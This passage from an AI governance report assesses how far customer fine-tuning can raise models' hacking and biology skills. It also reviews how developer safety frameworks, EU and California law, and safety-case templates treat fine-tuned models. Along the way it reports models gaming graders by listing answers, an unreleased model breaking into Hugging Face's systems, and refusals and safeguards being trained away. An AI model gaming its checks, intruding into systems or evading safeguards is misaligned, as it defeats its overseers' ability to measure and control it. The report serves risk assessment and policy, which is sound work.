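Practice alone could still improve a model's skill. In the Vienna project, reinforcement learning after the imitation stage cut failed attempts from 25 to eight. If a strong model already solved about 80% of some type of task, similar training might remove many of its remaining failures. But as with gpt-oss, the developer may already have made most of the easy improvements.

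How much a customer can improve a model depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.7 already scores 100% on the 12 Linux machines, so fine-tuning can't raise that score. Harder work leaves plenty of room for improvement, since GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's test. But practice tasks of that difficulty are much more expensive to build, and a model that rarely solves them would learn from them slowly. A security company with years of private test results is much better placed to try this than someone with $121 and a collection of student exercises.

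Such a customer would not need OpenAI's permission, because anyone can train the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and its developer would have no way to check the result. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks.

These projects trained models with at most 32 billion weights, most of which were far behind the best general models when training began. They are good evidence that a customer can bring a weak model close to the frontier on a narrow security task for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, but poor evidence about whether the same customer could push a frontier model further. The developer of a weaker model can therefore reasonably use the best general model's score on each type of task as a first guess at what a customer could reach through training, as long as a program can check success and the customer can build realistic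 practice tasks. Outflank's result suggests that even this guess can be too low.

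## Why hacking skill may respond to fine-tuning more than biological skill

The largest security gains came from small models that practised on machines where a program could check the result. Training a model by trial and error in a biology laboratory would be much slower and more expensive. This suggests that a customer could raise a model's hacking skill further than its biological skill for the same money. The argument makes four claims:

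- A program can check a hacking attempt within minutes, while a laboratory result takes days or weeks and often needs a skilled person.
- A customer can copy and reset a practice computer system at will, but not a laboratory experiment.
- Practice problems and worked solutions for hacking are public and plentiful.
- Much of the difficulty in biology is hands-on skill that text doesn't convey.

The evidence for the claims about checking and resetting is strong. The other two claims are only partly right.

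### Checking and resetting

A successful attack is usually obvious because the attacker can now read or do something that should be off limits. Wei and colleagues argue that this makes hacking unusually suitable for self-improvement, and that people have a reason to pay for it because software flaws can be profitable. Attacks can also be checked quickly. *Cyber-Zero* describes software that runs more than 300 challenges in under five hours by giving each its own isolated container, a packaged copy of a small computer system. An earlier version took one to three days.

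Containers also make practice systems easy to reset. Zhuo and colleagues found that setting up one challenge by hand could take an expert an hour, so they had a language model write the set-up files, which took half a second per challenge on average. 98% of the 658 challenges worked in all three runs. The software also changes details such as file locations between attempts, so a model can't succeed just by memorising them.

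Laboratory work has no equivalent. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a robot arm that learns laboratory tasks, points out that every attempt uses time and materials. A final measurement may also show that a procedure failed without showing which step went wrong.

Laboratory results are noisy too. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks and had it look for cheaper ways to make a protein. At first, repeats of the same mixture on one plate could vary by more than 40%. Better handling of the ingredients brought the typical variation down to 17%, but the team still ran each mixture four times.

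### What $10,000 buys

Scored attempts can cost a customer much less in hacking than in biology. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of 39 challenges from professional hacking competitions. The 117 attempts cost $42.47 with GPT-5.5, or about 36 cents each, and slightly more with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which a customer could download and train. Ginkgo Cloud Lab sells automated protein experiments, mostly for $39 to $199 a sample.

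| Scored attempt | Price | Attempts for $10,000 | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenge, GPT-5.5 | $0.36 | about 27,500 | Minutes to hours |
| Hacking challenge, DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.42 | about 24,000 | Minutes to hours |
| Cheapest protein test | $39 | 256 | 5–10 days |
| Protein made in bacteria and purified | $199 | 50 | Up to 3 weeks |

At GPT-5.5's price for hacking, the customer gets roughly 100 to 550 times as many scored attempts in hacking as in biology. This estimate counts each laboratory sample as one attempt and leaves out the costs of hosting the hacking challenges, running the model while it designs experiments, and updating the weights. A large customer might narrow the gap by negotiating a lower laboratory price, but testing each design four times would widen it, because 256 samples would then cover only 64 designs.

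Waiting for lab results may be a bigger obstacle than paying for them. Reinforcement fine-tuning normally needs new attempts after each update to the model. The small search agent that Jayadas and colleagues trained went through about 312 updates, which would take more than four years with five days between updates. A customer can order many samples at once but can't make cells grow faster. So it would make more sense to collect one large batch of results and use it for supervised fine-tuning, or to build a program that predicts results and can grade attempts.

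### Public practice material

Zhuo and colleagues took their 658 challenges from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025. They also collected 8,361 write-ups explaining how people solved challenges. Only 23% of the challenges had a matching write-up, but giving a model that write-up raised its success rate by up to 64% in relative terms. This produced more successful attempts for other models to imitate.

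However, most of this material comes from exercises with a known solution. There is much less public practice material for harder work, such as finding unknown flaws in real software.

Biology also has plenty of public text, including question sets that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. Useful records of what goes wrong in a laboratory seem harder to find. OpenAI had to create its own, partly by asking scientists to introduce mistakes into protocols they had used and describe what would happen. Hacking's advantage in practice material is smaller than its advantage in checking results.

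### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 76 of them internet access alone and the other 77 internet access plus the leading AI models of the time, with safety classifiers turned off.

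The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used in place of a dangerous one. They received goals but no protocols, and chose their own materials from a list. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). But people with AI got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

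The trial only partly supports the claim about hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But growing cells was the easiest core task, even though the researchers expected it to be hard because it takes practised technique. About 69% of people with AI and 55% of those without it succeeded.

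The AI users had more trouble assembling DNA, partly because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so a lack of physical skill was not the novices' only obstacle. Fine-tuning could plausibly reduce such mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology models already make fewer of them.

### From written scores to laboratory results

Another study gave novices similar AI models and tested them on biology tasks they could do at a computer. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a much larger effect than the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory. The two figures measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the benefit carries over from written answers to finished experiments, but they suggest that much of it is lost.

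Some of the skill that models show on biology benchmarks is lost even before anyone enters a laboratory. *LABBench2* (2026) found that models scored 26% to 46% lower than on an earlier set of biology tests when the questions were made more realistic, for example by removing the multiple-choice options and requiring models to find information in files. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write most benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

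The trial's main weakness is that so few participants finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

The trial may also understate what AI can do for a determined person. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what went wrong. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the people who ran the trial, adds that users may need time to learn to use the models well, and that other people may later build more useful tools around them. In one respect, though, the trial's design made an overstatement more likely, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the steps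 as separate tasks.

The larger problem in applying the trial to fine-tuning is that it tested neither specially trained models nor experienced scientists. A drug company's staff could spot many bad answers and would already have the hands-on lab skills, so a better model would probably help them more than the tested models helped the novices. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

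Still, the result surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several lowered their estimates of the risk. A developer should be cautious about treating a few extra points on a written test as a similar gain in laboratory ability. The developer can't easily run a trial like this on each customer's model to check, because this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

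### From practice challenges to defended networks

Whether hacking practice carries over to real attacks depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded software can run the program on their own computer and confirm that an attack works before using it. If the model has practised on real software, the attack is nearly the same task it practised.

A defended network is very different from a practice challenge because the attacker can't reset it. A model that has practised where failure has no consequences could learn to guess freely, which would get it detected on a real network.

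Nobody seems to have published an experiment that fine-tunes a model on practice challenges and then tests it against active defenders. The nearest results are not encouraging for an attacker. Even after training, gpt-oss couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, and some of the agents that Ondřej and colleagues trained did worse when only the network's addresses changed.

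Kassianik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 on their hacking challenges, 86.4% to 76.2%. But when the models investigated recorded attacks on a fictional company by searching its logs, Claude earned 93.9% of the points and DeepSeek 73.0%, and doubling DeepSeek's budget added less than one point. The investigations were defensive work, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the results suggest that success on challenges is a poor guide to how well a model can find its way around an unfamiliar organisation's systems.

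General models such as GPT-6 Astra can already break into many well-protected systems, but it is unknown how much of this skill a customer could add with practice challenges. An attacker can also partly avoid this problem by choosing a target they can copy and test in private, whereas someone planning a biological attack would still have to make the practical steps work in a laboratory.

### Why gpt-oss gained more in biology

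A study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI seems to contradict the argument. It is the only study that tried to raise the same model's skill in both fields, and they concluded that skill improved more in biology.

However, the biology training did not involve a laboratory. The model answered questions with known answers and looked for errors that OpenAI had planted, so it got automatic feedback there too. The biology tests were also written rather than practical, and another model graded the long answers about biological threats using detailed instructions from experts. The study therefore compared practice at hacking with practice at written biology, and can't show how either compares with practice in a laboratory.

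Most of the biology gain also came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, neither of which could improve hacking much. Without those effects, it isn't clear that one skill improved more than the other.

The study is evidence that an automatic check alone is not enough to make fine-tuning effective. OpenAI had hundreds of resettable challenges, but training on them did little to improve a model that already had extensive training in general agent work. If a strong model already does well on the available challenges, a customer would have to build harder ones, which could remove much of hacking's cost advantage.

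### Biology that a computer can check

A stronger objection is that a computer can check answers to many biological tasks in seconds. Some programs predict a protein's structure from its sequence, and others estimate whether two molecules will bind. A model can also practise on questions with an answer key. Narayanan and colleagues used checks of this kind to train ether0, their chemistry model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents with access to specialised biological models can help experts generate and test far more designs. For these tasks, a customer might be able to train a model about as cheaply as for hacking.

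This objection is right about many design and written tasks. But the program often only predicts what would happen in a laboratory. When the prediction is wrong, reinforcement fine-tuning rewards the model for the mistake, and the model can learn to make more such mistakes.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this makes a model worse. Suppose the grader accepts a share p of the model's answers, and a share q of those accepted answers is actually wrong. The share of all answers that are correct is then

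correct = p × (1 − q)

If training raises p from 40% to 60%, the customer sees the score rise by half. But if q rises from 10% to 50% at the same time, the share of correct answers falls from 36% to 30%. In general, the score rises while correctness falls if

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

The left side is the loss from a larger share of the accepted answers being wrong, and the right side is the gain from the grader accepting more answers. The problem can also get worse with each update, because wrong answers have more influence on the next update as they make up more of what the grader rewards.

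A customer can't tell from the training record alone, however detailed, that the grader is accepting wrong answers, because a wrong answer given full marks looks the same in the record as a right one. Moya and colleagues show that the customer needs outside information, such as independent checks on some of the accepted answers. In their experiment with a language model, the score rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such checks reversed the decline. Their analysis assumes that the grader never changes and never rejects a correct answer, which won't always hold in real training.

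Answer keys don't fully solve the problem either. Moya and colleagues describe earlier work in which models had to infer a general rule from examples. Many trained models instead listed the answer for each example, which passed the grader. A model could similarly get better at a biology test without getting better at planning an experiment.

For biological designs, an independent check often means a laboratory experiment. This brings back only part of the cost and delay, because the customer can check a small sample. The $10,000 that buys too few experiments for trial-and-error training could still pay for 256 of the cheapest checks. A company may also have old results that it can use for free.

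Hacking graders are sometimes wrong too. An agent can find the hidden string through a shortcut, and Zhuo and colleagues found four errors in the challenge collection they used. But a customer can usually test a suspicious success by running the same attack on a fresh copy of the system. Checking the grader therefore takes almost as little effort as using it, which may be hacking's most lasting advantage over biology as a target for fine-tuning.

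### What would narrow the gap

Automated laboratories could make biological practice much cheaper. In six months, Smith and colleagues tested 29,527 mixtures for making a protein and found one that made it for 40% less than the best published method. At Ginkgo Cloud Lab's lowest price, that many samples would cost about $1.2 million. The same number of hacking attempts with GPT-5.5 would cost about $10,700.

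But those thousands of tests ran in only six rounds. Each mixture needed about 20 hours to react, and people still had to prepare and load materials. Between rounds, staff also fixed problems with the ingredients and improved the cell extract. An automated laboratory can give a model a lot of data, but not yet the hundreds of quick cycles that reinforcement fine-tuning uses.

The team also chose a task that was easy to score, because the protein glows green. For another project, described in *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, OpenAI chose a DNA-joining reaction partly because it had a clear measure of success. Many experiments have no such measure. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, says in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* that a request for the best experiment has no right answer, which makes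 a proposed solution "really hard to verify".

Better feedback during an experiment could help with longer procedures. In Xu and colleagues' project, Claude Opus 5.5 controlled a robot arm. After each step, it wrote down what it thought had happened and checked this against a balance, a camera or another instrument, so it could find a mistake before the end. Its weights did not change, but it saved programs and notes that cut the time for repeated tasks by 22% to 59%. One pouring task took about 21 minutes on the first run and under nine on the third. Feedback on physical handling can therefore arrive in minutes, although a person still had to refill containers, and the tasks did not involve living cells.

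Records of old experiments may narrow the gap sooner for some customers. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) studied CRISPR screens, in which researchers alter many genes to find the few that affect a cell in a particular way. General language models chose better genes to test when they could see earlier results, and a system trained to learn from such results did better still. A drug company with thousands of past experiments could have a model choose one and immediately show it the recorded result. The model could then practise without waiting for a laboratory, but only on experiments the company had already run.

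## What company frameworks and laws say about fine-tuned models

The AI developer's own safety framework and the law determine whether anyone has to test a model that a drug company has trained on its old experiments. None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon clearly requires testing each customer's model. The laws mostly place duties on whoever uses very large amounts of computing power, and customers rarely use that much.

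### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework comes closest to a rule about fine-tuning services. In it, OpenAI promises to assess any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. Its examples include significant changes to how it offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if they mean its earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably apply. OpenAI decides whether a change requires a new assessment, and its Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

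One assessment could in principle cover every customer, but it would have to estimate the most dangerous model any of them could make. OpenAI says its tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model, using the model's highest settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. It mentions fine-tuning only for models whose weights it will release. But its rule of matching tests to an attacker's access also seems to cover customers who fine-tune a hosted model, because they can do much more to it than an ordinary user can. OpenAI could also read the rule more narrowly.

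A footnote covers models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes, compresses or trains to imitate a larger one. If the original was below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe its skill has risen significantly. This rule wouldn't help much if applied to customers' models, because OpenAI would usually need to measure skill to detect such a rise, and its automatic checks on those models test only for harmful answers.

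OpenAI retests some of its own specialised models. For example, it published new evaluations of its life-science model GPT-Rosalind-6, covering biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Testing fine-tuned versions is clearly practical for a few models a year. Testing thousands of customers' models would require cheaper tests or a way to choose which models need them.

OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a customer's version could reach High in biology even if a rival's free model were just as skilled. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguard requirements. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce it and stay more protective than the other developer.

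OpenAI defines its safety margin less precisely. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, promises "appropriate safety margins" and describes them by example. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. It did this with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level and that it had begun tightening security. It released the model four weeks later with a firm Critical rating.

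This rule is cautious, but its effect depends on what the testers try. A developer that never trains a model on biology may rule out a skill that a customer could add in a week. METR's complaint about OpenAI's unpublished biology thresholds also applies here.

OpenAI also records why it accepts a model's remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. Customer fine-tuning would be an obvious condition to include. OpenAI already noted in the first version of its framework, in 2023, that fine-tuning for a particular field may bring out more of a model's skill.

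Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the planned changes, which concern monitoring, alignment and security while OpenAI trains and uses its own models. It doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers.

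OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, before any release, and this rule could still matter to a fine-tuning service. If a customer's fine-tuning job on OpenAI's servers raised a model from High to Critical, a test at the end of the job would be too late to satisfy the rule.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about hacking, so a customer could fine-tune a model to be much better at breaking into computers without crossing any threshold for that skill.

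The policy is more specific about who might misuse a model in biology. Its threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic training, as CB-1 does. Its threshold for new weapons concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Such a team could afford almost any of the fine-tuning projects in the published research. The model would have to replace the work of specialists who number in the hundreds, and the baseline for comparison is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

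At this higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover unauthorised changes to a model, including changes to stolen weights. A customer who pays for fine-tuning is authorised to change the model, so this wording does not clearly cover their changes. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

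Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A customer's private fine-tuned model may not count as a public release, and opening a fine-tuning service is not a listed trigger for the extra analysis.

Anthropic's earlier rules were more explicit. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Under that version, testers were to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, and Anthropic was to do a full reassessment once six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version had committed Anthropic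 to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a convincing argument instead. That could produce better evidence than a fixed list of tests, but it leaves Anthropic to decide whether gathering the evidence should include training the model on biology.

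### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its third version (September 2025), sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the biology level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. Testers give the model tools and other additions to approximate the systems people will build with it. The company also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach before the critical level.

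Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. This rule would cover a major update from Google, but it is much less clear whether it covers a customer's fine-tuned copy, which Google may never measure. The first version of the company's framework, in 2024, planned new tests after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but this also referred to the company's own progress.

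Amazon promises to retest its models before major updates, but it is also unclear whether this covers training by customers. The omission matters more for Amazon because it sells deeper access to its models than most companies do.

| Company | Must tests include fine-tuning? | Attacker assumed in biology | Does a fine-tuning service trigger a new assessment? | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
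| OpenAI | Yes, if it will release the weights | Novices (High), experts (Critical) | It can | Assumes a model has crossed if it can't rule this out |
| Anthropic | Anthropic decides | People with basic training, or a team with millions of dollars | Not listed | A strong argument, with no fixed number |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | People with low to medium resources | Only through a general rule on more capable versions | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
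| Amazon | Not specified | Non-experts | Unclear | No published number |

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act gives all providers of general-purpose models, usually the companies that developed them, duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

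A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers of these riskier models can comply. Under its safety chapter, providers should use the best available methods to bring out a model's skills during testing, including fine-tuning. The testers' efforts must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. If the realistic attacker is a company with a reinforcement fine-tuning account and a good grader, testing the helpful-only model seems to fall short of this standard.

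The Code also asks for a safety margin to allow for any skill the tests missed and any improvement in the model after the assessment. Both allowances apply to fine-tuning. The Code does not set the size of the margin, and a provider can still disagree with regulators about which attackers are realistic.

A customer who modifies a model can become a provider too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the customer doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

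### What a third of the training compute costs

Suppose a frontier model took 10^26 operations to train. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^25. To see what a customer can buy, assume that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40% of its maximum speed. That comes to 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so

operations = (budget / $2) × 1.44 × 10^18

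| Budget | Chip-hours | Operations | Share of the line for this model | Share of the line if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 2,500 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2% | 22% |

The customer would have to spend about $46 million to reach a third of this model's training compute, or about $4.6 million to reach the substitute line. The substitute line may apply more often, because developers of closed models often keep their training compute secret. The actual costs would probably be higher, because a fine-tuning service charges more than the price of the chips, and reinforcement fine-tuning tends to use chips less efficiently.

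The result is different for a smaller open model. OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss model for 2.1 million chip-hours, and a third of that is 700,000 hours, or $1.4 million. The attacker with a seven-figure budget in OpenAI's study could cross that one-third threshold. But by the same arithmetic, training gpt-oss took about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Someone who crossed the threshold would probably take on documentation and copyright duties for the modification, but no duty to test it for biological or hacking skill.

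### Whether compute is a sensible measure

A small fine-tuning job can change a narrow skill a great deal. The Vienna team's final training of Qwen3 4B raised the model's success rate at gaining administrator rights on a set of Linux machines from 41% to 93%. That training took about 52 chip-hours, or at most about 7.5 × 10^19 operations on these assumptions. Even a third of 10^23 operations is more than 400 times as much. The training total leaves out the computing that a stronger model used to produce the examples, but adding it would probably not close the gap.

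A large fine-tuning job can also have very little effect. Many of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested had substantial further training on medical text, yet most showed no clear gain in medical knowledge over the originals. Compute measures how much training a customer did, but the effect depends on the data, the grader and the model's existing knowledge.

There is still a good case for the one-third rule. It is meant to decide who carries a provider's legal duties, and customers can estimate how much computing they will use before they start. A hospital that spends $50 teaching a model to rank genes shouldn't have to take on the duties of an AI company. A rule based on a model's skill would also require every customer to run dangerous-capability tests, which few could do well.

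The rule works only if the original developer deals with the smaller fine-tuning jobs. The Code's duty to match realistic attackers should make providers that follow it do so. But the rule fails if the provider tests only the model it sells, or if the original model is too small to fall under the systemic-risk rules. The field and the training method seem more useful than compute for deciding which customers' models to retest. For example, a $5,000 reinforcement fine-tuning job with a grader that scores hacking deserves more attention than a $1 million job on insurance claims.

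### California and NIST

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have addressed small fine-tuning jobs more directly. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $42 million, so the compute threshold would have been harder to reach than the cost threshold.

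Below those thresholds, the bill treated a fine-tuned version as a derivative of the original model. It required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications. Testing only the released model would not have met these requirements. In his veto message, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. That objection applies to any rule based on compute, though SB 1047's treatment of derivatives partly addressed it.

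SB 53, the law that California passed instead, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. A company is a frontier developer if it has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, counting any fine-tuning it does afterwards. A customer's fine-tuning job uses far fewer operations. The developer must publish a report before releasing a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and explain how they decide that a modification is substantial.

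Under SB 53, a developer that hosts a customer's fine-tuned model arguably releases a modified version of its own model, but whether the change is "substantial" depends largely on the developer's own criteria. If those criteria were based on compute, small fine-tuning jobs would almost never qualify.

The law also covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's framework does. OpenAI's document for regulators covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The company's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fine-tuned model could plausibly pose a risk covered by the law without approaching the harm that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent. However, the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on legal compute limits, so OpenAI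 could apply it to a small fine-tuned model that the law doesn't cover.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to consider how attackers could adapt a model, including by fine-tuning it. The second draft, from January 2025, added appendices on hacking and on chemical and biological misuse. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can ignore it more easily than the EU's rule, but it is easier to apply to small fine-tuning jobs because it sets no compute threshold for modified models.

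### The thresholds that models have already reached

If a model is below a threshold, the developer needs to assess whether a customer could fine-tune it past that threshold. If the model is already above it, the more urgent question is whether the safeguards would still work after fine-tuning.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's ratings for the two models the company released in November. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. In 2025, OpenAI rated the original GPT-5 High in biology as a precaution, but below High in cybersecurity.

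| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Next threshold that fine-tuning could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Critical | Critical in biology |
| GPT-5 | High | Below High | Critical in biology, High in cybersecurity |
| o4-mini and gpt-oss | Below High | Below High | High in either field |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 | No threshold in Anthropic's policy | CB-2 in biology |
| Nova 2 Lite | Below Amazon's threshold | Below Amazon's threshold | Amazon's threshold in either field |

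OpenAI has no hacking threshold above the one GPT-6.2 Astra has reached, so more hacking skill could make the model more dangerous without changing its rating. OpenAI would have to show that attackers can't use the skill, for example because the model refuses, monitoring catches them or only trusted people have access. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, but it has less effect on monitoring and vetting, which work outside the model's weights. OpenAI can't apply either of those once someone has downloaded a model.

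The remaining threshold in biology is Critical, which OpenAI defines partly by whether a model could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat. The customers best placed to fine-tune a model in biology are companies with many experts, so tests of how much the model helps novices would largely fail to measure this risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for High and Critical. Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes as thezvi, noted slightly lower results on the High evaluations and small progress on the Critical ones. He doubted that the models belonged at Critical in biology, but was not confident.

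SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside review, similarly found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump in skill. The testers had access to a version without any biological safeguards. However, all the versions they tested came from the same checkpoint with different safeguards, so the results don't show what further training in biology would add.

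GPT-5 is the most awkward case because approved customers can train it through Microsoft, and it is already at High in biology but below High in hacking. If a security company trains it on private hacking tasks, the provider needs either evidence that the model's hacking skill stays below High or High-level safeguards in case it doesn't. If a drug company trains it on laboratory records, the provider has to show that its safeguards still work on the trained version and that the new data haven't brought the model close to Critical.

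## Building a safety case for a model that customers can fine-tune

A model like GPT-5, which has reached OpenAI's High threshold in biology but not in hacking, needs two kinds of safety case: an inability argument for hacking and an argument from safeguards for biology. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, divides misuse safety cases the same way. Researchers have published a template for each kind, but neither covers a service that lets customers retrain the model.

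### Where fine-tuning breaks the published templates

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument, which is an argument that an AI lacks the skill to cause harm, in this case through hacking. The developer first lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In the main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the attack, in this case capture-the-flag challenges, and works out how people at different skill levels would score on them. The case holds if the AI can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice and the developer can show that its tests brought out the AI's full skill.

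Goemans and colleagues expect the most thorough tests to include fine-tuning, along with better prompts and tools. They add that a sophisticated attacker might have better training data than the developer, such as a private database of software flaws. They mainly mean governments, but once a developer sells fine-tuning, an ordinary security company could also train the model on better data than the developer has.

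Fine-tuning also weakens an earlier step in the template. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test the easiest attacks first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is reasonable for a general model, but a customer's fine-tuned model may be excellent at one difficult step and poor at everything else, so its failure on the easy attacks is much weaker evidence that it can't help with harder ones.

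Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from a model that is already dangerous without safeguards. A red team, hired to play the attackers, tries to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer then estimates

risk = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers who give up at different times. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. If r requests would take r/Q days without safeguards, and getting them past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

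chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

Suppose an attacker using a helpful-only model makes two requests a day and would reach a 10% chance of success after 60 requests, or 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 50 days, reaching 10% takes 80 days, and many attackers would have given up by then.

Fine-tuning can change both numbers. Training away refusals could shorten the 50 days, although filters that run outside the model would still slow the attacker down. Training on biology could raise the 10%. The template treats the helpful-only model as the worst case, an assumption that matters most when safeguards fail. In a simulation of a sudden and complete failure, risk took three months to reach the developer's limit, so responding within the promised one month left time to spare. If fine-tuning made the model more skilled, risk could reach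 the limit sooner.

The template also relies on the claim that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Offering a fine-tuning service weakens that claim because it gives customers part of that ability.

### An inability argument in five premises

For a model that is still below a threshold, a developer could argue as follows:

1. The developer has identified the strongest customer it can reasonably expect.
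2. The developer's own attempt to make the model dangerous is at least as good as that customer's would be.
3. The developer's tests track the harm it is trying to prevent.
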